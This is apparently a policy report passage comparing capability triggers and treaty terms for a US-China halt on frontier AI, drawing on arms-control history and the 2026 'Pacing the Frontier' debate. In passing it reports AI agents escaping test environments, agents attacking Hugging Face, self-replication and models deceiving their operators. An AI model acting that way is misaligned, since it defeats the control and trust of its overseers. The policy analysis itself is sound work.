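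Russia was not part of the Lima commitment. In Shenzhen the American, Chinese and Russian leaders issued a joint declaration that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", and agreed to talk about reducing nuclear risks. Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) describes the declaration without mentioning any promise about AI. It also says that three-way negotiations would be neither fair nor realistic while China's arsenal is so much smaller.

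The United States and China agreed on human control over the use of nuclear weapons because the rule restricts one use of AI and leaves its development alone. The agreement is therefore a limited precedent for a capability-triggered halt, since a state could fully comply while training the world's most capable model.

China has been less willing to make commitments on other weapons. In September its deputy ambassador to the United Nations, Sun Lei, urged governments to approach military AI cautiously to avoid miscalculation and an arms race, but seven months earlier China had declined to endorse the A Coruña principles on military AI.

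### Neither government wants to slow down

Both governments have been explicit about the limits of their concern. Before the Washington summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" and that China did too. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but Chinese officials have not called for a slowdown either. Asked about American calls for one, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that China puts equal emphasis on development and security, according to Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026).

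Chinese state media treated those calls, from Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, as a trick. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports that China Daily called them a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance and that Global Times saw a "Cold War playbook". Guo warned against "fearmongering". The suspicion has some basis, because Amodei does want to keep authoritarian states from building powerful AI first.

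The editorials are still weak evidence that Beijing would reject any limit. China Daily objected that a framework excluding China would not be global, which is a complaint about who writes the rules. Two weeks later Guo called dialogue with the United States an important pathway towards AI that benefits everyone, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). In October the foreign minister, Wang Yi, urged the two countries to discuss "globally-applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-US joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026).

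American officials have said less about China's warnings on AI than about its wish to make the United Nations the main channel for governing it. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and rejected what he called a "globalist scheme of control". To Washington, a Chinese proposal for worldwide rules can look like an attempt to constrain the country that leads in AI. Cui Fan, a Chinese trade economist quoted by Global Times, thinks the United States wants to manage the risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage.

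Each side also describes the other's models as the danger. Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, wrote in September that American models such as Anthropic's Mythos could seriously threaten China's critical infrastructure. Bessent has said much the same about Chinese models. A minister who sees the rival's AI as the main threat will want more capable AI for his own country, even if he worries that it might escape.

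## Comparing triggers by their chance of acceptance

A government that sees its rival's models as the main danger will still find some triggers easier to accept than others. Five questions help to sort the seven candidates:

- How much does a state gain by having the capability?
- Would the harm reach both rivals?
- Do states have substitutes for it?
- Could outsiders test for it without learning secrets?
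- Do current models already have it?

States are most likely to accept a trigger if they would gain little from the capability, both rivals would suffer from it, good substitutes exist, outsiders could safely test for it and no current model has it. If a current model already had the capability, the halt would start on the day the agreement took effect.

No published study rates the triggers on these questions, so the ratings below are this report's judgement. A reasonable reader could place several of them one step higher or lower. "Uplift" means help that lets people make a weapon they could not have made alone.

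| Trigger | Gain to a state | Harm to both rivals | Substitutes | Testable without exposing secrets | Current models have it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical uplift | Low: states have trained scientists | High: a contagious disease crosses borders | High: state laboratories | Medium: the test questions can be dangerous | Medium: the best trial was inconclusive |
| Loss-of-control behaviour | Low: armies want models that obey | Medium: escapes so far have done local harm | High: obedient models do the same work | Medium: testers must watch the model closely | Medium: agents have escaped from tests, but not for long |
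| Self-replication | Low: operators can copy a model themselves | High: copies could spread to any country | High: ordinary copying | High: a mock network is enough | Medium: models have much of the hacking skill it needs |
| Mass persuasion | Medium: influence abroad, though it fades | Low: a state can choose whose public to target | High: broadcasters, advertisers and human agents | High: volunteers and public issues are enough | High: models beat expert persuaders in text |
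| Strategic planning | Medium: a good plan still needs forces to carry it out | Low: a state can plan against its rival | Medium: human staffs, with uneven experience | Low: realistic scenarios reveal real plans | Medium: models draft plans of uncertain quality |
| Automated AI research | High: it speeds up every later model | Medium: a runaway process threatens both, but the leader gains first | Medium: human researchers, who are slower | Low: the evidence shows rivals how to go faster | Medium: AI leads some of the work at one company |
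| Cyber attack | High: spying and sabotage | Medium: criminals hit everyone, but states can aim | Medium: human hackers, who are scarce | Low: a test can reveal secret flaws and targets | High: a model has beaten the hardest British test |

The rows run from the easiest trigger to accept to the hardest. Automated research and cyber attack are at the bottom because a large enough military gain can outweigh everything else, so the order differs from what adding up the ratings would give. Self-replication has the best ratings but comes third because the US and Chinese governments have said more about weapons in private hands and about human control. Both signed the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, which warned of "intentional misuse or unintended issues of control" (quoted in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, 2024).

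Some of the ratings depend on how the trigger is worded. A model that spreads through other people's computers has to break into them, so a clause about the *ability* to self-replicate would cover much of what a spy agency wants from a hacking tool. The agency would lose almost nothing under a clause about a model that copies itself without orders. The wording matters for deception too, because an intelligence service might welcome a model that can deceive foreigners, and only a model that deceives its own operators is useless to everyone. The "high" for shared harm in the first row applies to contagious diseases but not to nerve agents, which harm only the people near the release.

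### What the persuasion experiments found

The evidence on persuasion is recent and unusually good. According to AISI's *How do AI models persuade?*, an earlier study in *Science* by AISI and several universities tested 19 models on more than 700 political issues with over 76,000 participants. The study did not settle whether AI could beat skilled people who were trying hard to win.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), by researchers from AISI and the University of Oxford, describes four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. The human persuaders included members of the public, winners of an online persuasion tournament, world championship debaters and professional canvassers. AI was more persuasive than all of them. It shifted attitudes by 5.9 percentage points more than canvassers from a British fundraising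 firm did, although the canvassers had typically held about 10,000 previous conversations and had received the topics a week in advance.

The AI's advantage seems to come from speed and volume. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters' messages averaged about 54 words and took around a minute and a half. It made about 37 checkable claims in each conversation. When the researchers held it to human speed and length, it made about 12, and debaters who had trained against it could match it. The claims didn't have to be true, since participants were hardly more likely to feel that their partner had lied when more of its claims were inaccurate.

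In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated conversation, talking to a canvasser raised the average gift by about 7p and talking to the AI raised it by about 21p.

When the researchers contacted participants from the first three experiments again, five to ten months later, the AI's influence on their attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' influence was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to give. Participants were also paid volunteers who chatted with a stranger for a median of 14 minutes, which a government would struggle to get foreign voters to do. These limits are the main reason for rating the gain to a state as "medium".

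Intelligence services may care less about persuading mass audiences than about persuading a few individuals. In *Espionage in Our AI Future*, an article in the CIA's journal, Mulligan (2026) urges the agency to consider how AI could make its case officers, who recruit and run foreign agents, more persuasive. Mulligan, a former case officer now at RAND, is giving his own opinion and says little about what the agency already does. Recruiting an agent can take months, and the AISI-Oxford experiments did not test persuasion for that long, but a service needs only a few successes.

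The American armed forces have shown interest in influencing larger audiences. The Intercept (2025) obtained a US Special Operations Command document that sought machine-learning software to "influence foreign target audiences" and "suppress dissenting arguments". *Artificial Intelligence and Military Information Support Operations in Strategic Competition* (2025), from the command's Joint Special Operations University, recommends that special forces build AI into influence operations against Russia and China. *Channeling Augustus*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, supports using AI agents for such operations abroad but opposes using them on Americans.

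All of this evidence is American, but that may reflect how openly Americans publish more than who wants the capability most. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that if both sides in a contest use the best models, power may pass to the companies that build them, since those companies can decide which positions a model will argue for. That possibility could worry Beijing. Still, neither government is likely to give up its next model just because the current one is good at raising money.

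### Two published rankings

At least two studies have looked for common ground between the United States and China in other ways. Neither ranks triggers, but both can be compared with the table.

Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, compared government and company documents from the two countries. They collected 44 documents in April 2024, 30 of them Chinese, sorted 430 passages by topic, and graded the overlap on each topic as strong, moderate or weak. The overlap was strong on transparency towards users and on reliability. It was moderate on dangerous capabilities, which they graded as a single topic, though they also commented on particular capabilities.

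| Capability | Overlap Siddiqui and colleagues found | Place in the table above |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | "Quite strong" | 1st |
| Self-replication and evading human control | Some Chinese concern, much more American | 2nd and 3rd |
| Persuasion | Little recognition in China | 4th |
| Cyber attack | Some common ground | 7th |

The main disagreement is over cyber attack. Siddiqui and colleagues found worry in both countries that AI could help with malware or hacking, and particular concern in American documents about helping adversaries' cyber forces. Fear of a rival's hackers doesn't give a government a reason to give up its own, so two governments can describe a danger in similar terms and still both refuse a trigger based on it.

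Similar wording can also refer to different tests. A Chinese state-linked think tank, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, classed hazardous chemicals as a kind of illegal content, alongside gambling and pornography. President Biden's 2023 order on AI treated the danger as the help a model gives beyond what people can already find on the internet. A model that repeats a textbook passage about a poison might fail the Chinese test and pass the American one. The two governments could therefore agree on a biological or chemical trigger and later disagree about whether a model had met it.

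Siddiqui and colleagues' evidence is also dated. Their American evidence relies heavily on the Biden order, now revoked, and they finished collecting documents before China published the first version of its AI Safety Governance Framework. Chinese concern about loss of control would probably look stronger in documents collected today.

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, studied joint research. They considered four risks of working with a rival:

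- The work might advance dangerous AI everywhere.
- It might help the rival more than the country sharing its knowledge.
- It might expose secrets.
- It might give the rival a chance to cause harm, for example by planting a hidden flaw.

They judged that research on verification methods and on shared protocols would be easier than sharing infrastructure or evaluating models together. This is a problem for a capability trigger, which depends on evaluation. Testing a model's hacking ability may require sensitive information. Teaching a rival how to get the best performance out of a model may also improve the rival's models. For instance, the instruction "Think step by step" is useful in tests, and some developers now include it in their models' standing instructions.

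Bucknall and colleagues agree with the table about cyber tests, but they also regard tests for biological and chemical weapons as sensitive, and the table puts that trigger first. They differ partly because Bucknall and colleagues were asking whether rivals should develop tests together, while a trigger could rely on tests that each country ran at home, if each trusted the other's results. That trust is very uncertain, which is why the table rates testing for this trigger only as "medium".

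The US and China are currently holding talks on testing practices, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. These talks are closer to writing protocols than to evaluating models jointly, so they fit both studies fairly well. Siddiqui and colleagues had recommended government talks on testing and on keeping advanced AI from non-state actors.

Ranking the triggers by urgency gives a very different order. Sisson, in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, sets out three ways to decide which military AI dangers to address first: by probability times seriousness, by the number of foreseeable ways things could go wrong, or by how soon the technology will be ready. She sees no basis for trusting one of them more than the others. Ranking the triggers by readiness would put cyber attack and persuasion first, because current models already have both capabilities. By that measure,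 cyber attack is both the most urgent trigger and the one governments are least likely to accept. Sun Chenghao, who replied to Sisson in the same publication, warns that ranking by readiness can overlook an immature technology that advances suddenly, as automated research might.

### The triggers that restrain least

The triggers at the top of the table may be acceptable mainly because they would rarely stop anybody. Biological uplift is the clearest case. Drafters have to decide whether the trigger takes a model's safeguards into account. If it does, a company can avoid the halt by adding filters that block dangerous answers. If it doesn't, the trigger may already have fired, because Anthropic can't rule out that its strongest models have reached its CB-1 level. Governments would probably choose the version that counts safeguards, which would be useful against terrorists but would not halt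 training.

Proof also takes time. In the 2025 novice trial, 6.6% of those without AI completed the core tasks. By the standard formula for comparing two groups, a trial would need about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. That is about four times as many as in the 2025 trial. Developers would probably have released better models by the time such a trial finished.

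A trigger based on loss-of-control behaviour would tend to fire late, because the clearest evidence is an escape that has already happened. It might not fire at all if the developer could blame a badly built test environment, as OpenAI could have done after its agents attacked Hugging Face. A self-replication test on a mock network could fire earlier. But a model would pass it partly by hacking, and a defence ministry that noticed this would raise the same objections as it does to a cyber trigger. Making a trigger fire earlier generally lowers its rank in the table.

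Other triggers would bind only outsiders, as a rule to keep dangerous models away from criminals would.

A weak trigger can be worth signing even if it makes a stronger one less likely later. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a strong trigger would prevent 100 units of harm and a weak one 5, and that the two governments would sign the weak one immediately but have only a 10% chance of ever agreeing on the strong one. Waiting for the strong trigger prevents 10 units of harm on average. Signing the weak one first prevents 5 + 100*a* units on average, where *a* is the chance of getting the strong one afterwards. Signing the weak trigger is therefore better as long as *a* is above 5%, so it does harm only if it cuts the chance of a stronger agreement by more than half. If the weak trigger prevented no harm itself, any fall in that chance would make signing it the worse choice.

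The argument for expecting *a* to rise is that rivals have to learn how to work together, and a weak trigger would require them to agree on definitions, exchange test results and decide whom to call. Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon policy chief who also replied to Sisson, wants the two countries to begin with "no-regrets" steps, such as a shared list of types of AI incident, and expects these to lay the foundation for a broader dialogue. Bucknall and colleagues cite the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. Two years later the two countries ratified their 1974 treaty limiting underground tests to 150 kilotons.

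The same history also supports the opposite view, that a weak agreement can delay a stronger one. The 150-kiloton limit was about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb, so the superpowers had given up little. The 1963 treaty had already relieved much of the public pressure for a complete ban by reducing fallout. A weak AI trigger could have the same effect. Leaders would announce that they had dealt with the danger, and supporters of the next proposal would have to show why that wasn't enough. Both superpowers eventually stopped testing, but the end of the Cold War explains that at least as well as the treaties do.

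A trigger that rarely fires can also build only limited trust. Until it fires, neither government has to give anything up to comply, so neither learns whether the other would actually stop. This weakens the nuclear precedent, because the superpowers could watch each other obey the 1963 treaty every year. Recent US-Chinese understandings on human control are also weak precedents, because they have given neither side any practice in stopping development.

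The argument for replacement is therefore stronger when a trigger only leads to better filters, because such a trigger doesn't prepare the parties for anything harder. If a trigger instead requires both sides to stop something, even briefly, and to show that they have stopped, the argument for building trust is stronger.

### If leaders came to expect loss of control

The order in the table assumes that leaders hold roughly the views they express now. If they came to think that loss of control was likely, they would give more weight to the danger of continuing relative to the gain from a lead, and the order would probably change as follows.

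| Place | Present beliefs | If leaders expected loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Biological and chemical uplift | Loss-of-control behaviour |
| 2 | Loss-of-control behaviour | Self-replication |
| 3 | Self-replication | Automated AI research |
| 4 | Mass persuasion | Biological and chemical uplift |
| 5 | Strategic planning | Cyber attack |
| 6 | Automated AI research | Mass persuasion |
| 7 | Cyber attack | Strategic planning |

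Automated research rises furthest in the ranking when leaders expect to lose control of AI, because its military value depends on making AI improve quickly, and they would see that speed as the danger. Cyber attack rises less. A model needs hacking skills to escape, but one that can hack and still obeys its operators is as useful as before. Biological uplift falls only because other triggers overtake it.

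This change could also make the triggers themselves stronger. Finke assumes that states with a stronger belief in large-scale AI risk would care less about sovereignty, precedent and whether everyone can verify a condition, and so relatively more about whether the condition captures the real danger. That would help an automated-research trigger, because the evidence for it is informative but hard for outsiders to check. He draws an analogy to nuclear weapons. President Kennedy reportedly put the chance of the Cuban Missile Crisis leading to nuclear war at one in three or higher, and states later accepted unprecedented international inspections.

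Finke's analogy is less encouraging than he suggests. Inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty applied mainly to states without nuclear weapons. The 1963 test ban came less than a year after the missile crisis, yet it still excluded underground tests because of a dispute over inspections. Frightened leaders would probably also resist an AI trigger that required foreigners to examine classified models.

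If an American model escaped and damaged Chinese networks, Beijing might conclude that the United States was reckless and demand that American companies stop, while continuing its own work. For both governments to accept a halt, each would have to believe that its own models could escape. But if both believed that, they might not want a capability trigger at all. Its main political advantage is that governments can sign it while they still disagree about the danger, and governments that already agreed would have less reason to wait for a test result before stopping.

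## Terms that lower the military cost of a halt

Most officials do not yet believe that their own country's models could escape, so drafters who want a halt before that changes have to reduce the military disadvantage of stopping. In the two-state model, whether a state stops depends on how much it gains by leading, how much it loses if the other state leads, and how much danger it perceives. Whether it cheats depends on these and on how long the cheating would stay hidden. A treaty's terms can change all four factors.

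Nobody has measured the effects of the eight terms below, so the entries are judgements.

| Term | Gain from leading | Loss from being led | Perceived danger | Detection time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger set before the capability is useful | Lower | Lower | Lower | Same |
| Freeze at the present level | Same | Lower | Same | Longer |
| Limits on use, not training | Same | Same | Lower | Longer |
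| Defensive use allowed | Same | Lower | Same | Longer |
| Shared access or benefits | Lower | Lower | Same | Shorter at shared sites |
| Agreed ratio between rivals | Lower | Lower | Same | Same |
| Short renewable term | Lower | Lower | Same | Same |
| Staged entry | Same | Same | Higher, as evidence builds | Shorter |

A lower perceived danger is a drawback, because it makes continuing more attractive.

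### Stopping early and keeping what exists

AISI estimated early in 2026 that the length of hacking task a model can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that pace, a trigger set at a quarter of an agreed dangerous length would take effect two doublings, or about nine months, before models reached that length. Armed forces would not yet have a working tool to give up. But if progress ran twice as fast, the margin would shrink to less than five months. An early trigger would also mean that sceptical officials had seen less evidence of danger.

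A freeze lets each side keep its existing systems. Scher and colleagues designed their draft to stop further advances towards superintelligence while allowing continued use of current AI. A ministry would keep its planning software and code scanners, and would give up only a model that nobody has trained. Officials would probably miss such a model less than a tool their staff use every day.

Military power can still grow during a freeze on training. An army that ran the same model on ten times as many chips, with better software around it, would get more out of it each year. Inspectors would also have to tell running a model from training one on the same hardware. Scher and colleagues add that models trained at their ceiling once an agreement took effect would be more capable than models trained at that scale today.

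### Limiting use and permitting defence

Limits on the use of AI set armed forces back least, because AI training continues. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, considers military AI the most tractable subject for US-Chinese talks, since both countries want to avoid unintended escalation. Commercial rivalry and distrust over Covid-19 hinder talks on other subjects. China Books Review's *Before parity* suggests extending the 2024 promise of human control over nuclear weapons to cover AI-accelerated threats to biosecurity.

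McGuire, who led US policy on AI and China in Biden's National Security Council, is more pessimistic in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*. He thinks nuclear weapons are "likely a class of one", the only military capability for which both governments would willingly forgo AI. The November understanding on human involvement in major operations may be a second case, but the governments give up very little under it.

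A clause permitting defensive work would reduce the harm to a state that falls behind, since a state with well-repaired networks suffers less if its rival cheats. Drafters could let agencies keep improving tools that find software flaws if they report every flaw to the software's maker within, say, 30 days. Makers could confirm the reports they received, but they could not know whether an agency had withheld other flaws.

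Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that "the best counter for a sophisticated AI is a better one". If they are right, a halt that allowed defensive uses of AI would soon end up allowing training too. They also point out that Anthropic's decision to give Mythos to selected defenders first only delayed the spread of the offensive capability. This objection is weaker, because a delay is useful if defenders repair their systems in the meantime.

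### Sharing the benefits

Scher and colleagues propose attracting reluctant states by offering them security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. A country that can already use good models for medicine and industry loses less by not training its own.

Dodge and Hochberg cite Atoms for Peace as a warning. President Eisenhower proposed the programme in 1953 so that countries could share nuclear materials and expertise for civilian purposes, but some of the technology and trained staff ended up in weapons programmes. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied.

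A company can share AI more safely by letting foreign users query a model without handing it over. But the company can also cut those users off, and Beijing would be very unlikely to rely on a service that Washington could end at any time.

China mainly wants chips. McGuire says that at the one official AI dialogue under Biden, in 2024, the United States sent technical experts and China sent diplomats who complained about export controls. This is one side's account, but Chinese officials have often made the same complaint in public. Chips would reduce China's loss from a halt more than anything else on offer, but they would also let it cheat faster. In Gan's model, a follower with as much computing power as the leader catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12, which leaves American inspectors much less time to notice cheating.

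### The parity problem

Any ceiling on AI development determines how much of its advantage the leader keeps. Suppose the United States is eight months ahead, as McGuire estimates. If both countries stop at their current levels, China accepts being eight months behind for as long as the agreement lasts. If both may train up to the current American level, China catches up and the United States loses its lead. A ceiling between the Chinese and American levels would divide the loss, and each government would see its own share as too large. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their draft would give up the American lead.

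Ratios are the traditional compromise in arms control, as in the Washington Naval Treaty. An AI treaty would most naturally count computing power. McGuire expects China to produce about 2% as much of it as American firms this year, while Mahmood estimates about 4%. A ratio based on current output would therefore be between 25:1 and 50:1, which Beijing would regard as an insult. The 5:3 ratio that Japan accepted in 1922 would allow China 15 to 30 times what it makes now, which would be hard for an American president to defend. Production figures also leave out the chips that Chinese companies smuggle in or rent abroad.

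Mahmood finds no case in which two unequal states agreed to regulate a strategically critical technology in a way that made the leader lose its overall advantage or held back the weaker state's development. The naval treaty, however, did hold back Japan's construction for more than a decade.

China's position on nuclear arms shows how a trailing state reasons. In 2025 it had about 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia had more than 5,000 each. Beijing says those two countries must reduce their arsenals first and has refused three-way limits. According to McGuire, leading Chinese military strategists describe arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and believe that Soviet concessions contributed to the Soviet decline. He adds that Chinese leaders never went through anything like the Cuban Missile Crisis, which he credits with leading to the first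 agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union.

China accepts limits when they no longer hold it back. It signed the comprehensive ban on nuclear tests in September 1996, two months after finishing its last series of tests, though neither it nor the United States has ratified the treaty. China might similarly sign an AI halt once it had a model it considered good enough.

American critics of AI arms control disagree about what China wants. Dodge and Hochberg say it has a "strong preference" for controls, because it is behind, would cheat, and could count on American courts to enforce the rules in the United States. McGuire says China is extremely unlikely to accept meaningful constraints. They may be describing different agreements. A trailing state would welcome a limit that slowed the leader more than itself and would refuse one that preserved the gap. The claim that China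 already intends to cheat rests mainly on its record in trade agreements, which suggests this but doesn't prove it.

### Should the United States lengthen its lead first?

McGuire wants to solve the parity problem by widening the American lead over China from eight months to 18 or 24. The United States would close the loopholes in its export controls and meanwhile limit its dialogue with China to safety. He expects that Beijing would then see even modest limits on American AI as a gain, and would comply because superior American models might catch it cheating. Anthropic, in a set of scenarios for 2028, also expects that safety talks are most likely to succeed if the United States has secured its advantage in computing power. In Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, supports keeping the lead but would engage China directly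 at the same time.

The argument has some force, because a state that expects to catch up within a year has little reason to stop. But the Cold War record fits it poorly. In 1962 the Soviet Union had far fewer long-range missiles than the United States. It kept building for a decade and accepted caps in 1972, when the two countries were roughly level.

Lengthening the lead would also take time. If export controls cut China's progress to half the American pace, which is a generous assumption, the gap would grow by half a month each month. Extending the lead from eight months to 18 would take 20 months, and extending it to 24 would take 32. AI might pass any sensible trigger long before then. Bauschard asks how China would react to an overwhelming American advantage, and sabotage is one plausible reaction.

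### Exit rules and Finke's proposal

A time limit makes both sides less likely to refuse, since neither has to accept its position permanently. Finke studied how such agreements end and lists the terms of each treaty he surveyed. The table follows his account except for the Non-Proliferation Treaty's notice period, which is three months rather than the six he gives.

| Agreement | Duration | Notice to leave | Departures |
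|---|---|---|---|
| START | 15 years, with 5-year extensions | 6 months | None |
| Washington Naval Treaty | About 14 years at least | 2 years, no reason needed | Japan |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 25 years at first | 3 months | North Korea, disputed |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | Unlimited | 12 months, but not during a war | None |
| ABM Treaty | Unlimited | 6 months | United States |
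| Biological Weapons Convention | Unlimited | 3 months | None |
| Paris Agreement | Unlimited | 1 year, after the first 3 | United States, twice |
| Vienna Convention and Montreal Protocol on ozone | Unlimited | 1 year, after the first 4 | None |

Several of these treaties allow a state to leave only if "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests, but the state itself judges whether they have. In each of the three military departures, the treaty restricted something that the state that left badly wanted, namely ships, missile defences or a bomb. An AI halt would also restrict something states badly want.

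Finke judges possible conditions for loosening an agreement by four properties. Two of them, accuracy and verifiability, came up earlier in connection with triggers. *Preservation of sovereignty* means that a state can still get out if its view of the risks changes, which matters more for AI because those views may change quickly. *Precedent* means that a similar condition has worked before. He grades seven types of condition:

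| Condition for loosening the limits | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| A fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI development project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
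| Enough progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| A condition that the parties specify later | Not applicable | Not applicable | High | Medium |

Progress in preparedness is the most accurate condition for loosening the limits, but it is hard to define. A council of experts could declare AI development safe, but a government might weigh the dangers differently and resent being overruled. Counting incidents is easier, but an opponent of loosening could stage one, and a period without incidents under the limits is weak evidence of what would happen without them.

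Finke therefore combines several types in a scenario where the NATO countries and China cap the computing power used in training, and the United States leads by about seven months. The agreement lasts five years, during which a new organisation proposes conditions for raising the cap. These conditions must cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties can't agree on them, they may extend the agreement by two years or end it. The agreement is modelled on the Vienna Convention of 1985, whose members committed to research and agreed on binding cuts two years later, but here the limits would apply from the first day.

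A member could withdraw with four months' notice. Finke chose that period because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre took about four months, so members would have time to react if a country outside the agreement began to catch up. If there were no such country, he would not include a withdrawal clause. The notice would be less useful between the United States and China, because a state that planned to leave could train staff, stockpile chips and refine its methods before announcing its departure.

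Finke's ranking of the properties (accuracy, sovereignty, verifiability, then precedent) depends on leaders fearing AI as much as leaders feared nuclear war in the 1960s. Neither Trump nor Xi has spoken as if he does. By Finke's reasoning, less frightened governments would care more about verifiability and precedent, which are both reasons to prefer a plain time limit.

Companies that expected a halt to end at a plain time limit would spend it preparing to resume, so inspectors might have to police preparation too. Extension needs agreement, so the side keener to resume can refuse it. Five years also seems too long given Gan's estimate that two wary rivals would keep a halt for about 19 months. One-year terms would fit that estimate better and limit what either side could lose, but companies would then lobby against renewal every year.

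A halt that a capability has already triggered needs a condition for loosening, even though Finke suggests that limits defined by capability might not, since they don't rely on a proxy for danger. The model that triggered the halt will not lose that capability, so the parties have to agree on what would make it safe to continue.

### Staged entry and the calls to pace AI

Scher and colleagues propose reaching their full agreement in stages. Governments could build ways to verify compliance before anyone gave up a valuable capability, so violations would be detected sooner once limits on those capabilities began. AI company employees asked for the same sequence in the summer of 2026.

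Their open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", appeared on 28 July. The software blogger Simon Willison reported 1,324 signatures, including those of OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei. According to Fortune (2026), the signatories wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to pace progress deliberately, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that they did not ask for a stop or a pause. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), they went to the government because no single laboratory felt able to slow down alone.

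Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, identify three claims behind the request for an option to slow down: companies are close to fully automating AI research, doing so would be very risky, and such an option is a good way to deal with that risk. They are unsure about the claims but support preparing anyway, because it would do little harm if the fears proved overblown. A defence ministry could accept that reasoning, since tools for slowing down would not weaken its forces until somebody used them.

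Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further in September. He asked for outside evaluators inside each company, joint limits among companies in democratic countries, and then coordination with authoritarian governments. He wrote that "pacing does not mean halting", and hoped for an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability. Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) describes his four levels of global agreement, from easiest to hardest:

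- a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons
- tests of models before release, possibly through a global standards body
- a speed limit on AI that improves itself
- a full slowdown or pause

Amodei argues that a speed limit "gives up relatively little strategic advantage", and the arithmetic supports this. Suppose AI lets a country progress at twice the old pace, and an agreement holds both sides to 1.25 times. A country that secretly ran at full speed would gain three-quarters of a month of progress, measured at the old pace, on its rival each month. If the rival had stopped completely, the cheater would gain two months each month, so cheating on the speed limit yields less than 40% of the advantage of cheating on a halt.

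The speed limit is much harder to check than a halt. Amodei compared it to Cold War caps on missiles, and The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* replies that satellites could count missiles, but nobody can measure a rate of self-improvement from outside. Any large training run violates a halt, while inspectors enforcing a speed limit would have to show that a permitted activity was going too fast.

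### How the governments replied

Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported Amodei's essay within two days. Within three days, Trump had called the fear of AI a "hoax". He also said that "whoever wins AI, wins", and he said much the same in November. Bessent said of a Chinese lead that "nothing else would matter". If Trump and Bessent meant what they said, they left little room for any treaty term to work.

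Washington's later actions were milder. The White House accord of 29 September included outside auditors, which resembles Amodei's first step. The dialogue with Beijing began the same month. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, had urged both sides to use the dialogue to discuss moderating the speed of AI development, but neither government mentioned speed in its summary.

China's foreign ministry did not endorse a slowdown, and state media were harsher. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the Global Times accusing Amodei of wanting to "curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". The accusation is partly fair. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei insists that a slowdown must not let Beijing overtake the United States, and he supports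 restrictions on chips and on copying American models. He was asking China to slow down and stay behind, which a trailing state would probably refuse even if it shared his fears.

Smaller Western companies objected too. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian company Cohere, complained that a handful of laboratories in one country would decide how fast everyone may advance.

Amodei kept the same combination in his November essay, wanting talks with China while "holding the line on export controls". Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks that making superintelligence safe would take many years of slowdown, far longer than any American lead. He would have the United States pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If China were still determined to race, he would have the United States resume as slowly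 as it could without losing.

Such a pause would make China think the United States more likely to stop, which is decisive if both governments would rather stop together. If China would continue whatever the United States did, the United States would lose months of its lead. Published estimates of how fast China could catch up imply that American negotiators would have between six months and a year to find out which of these is true.
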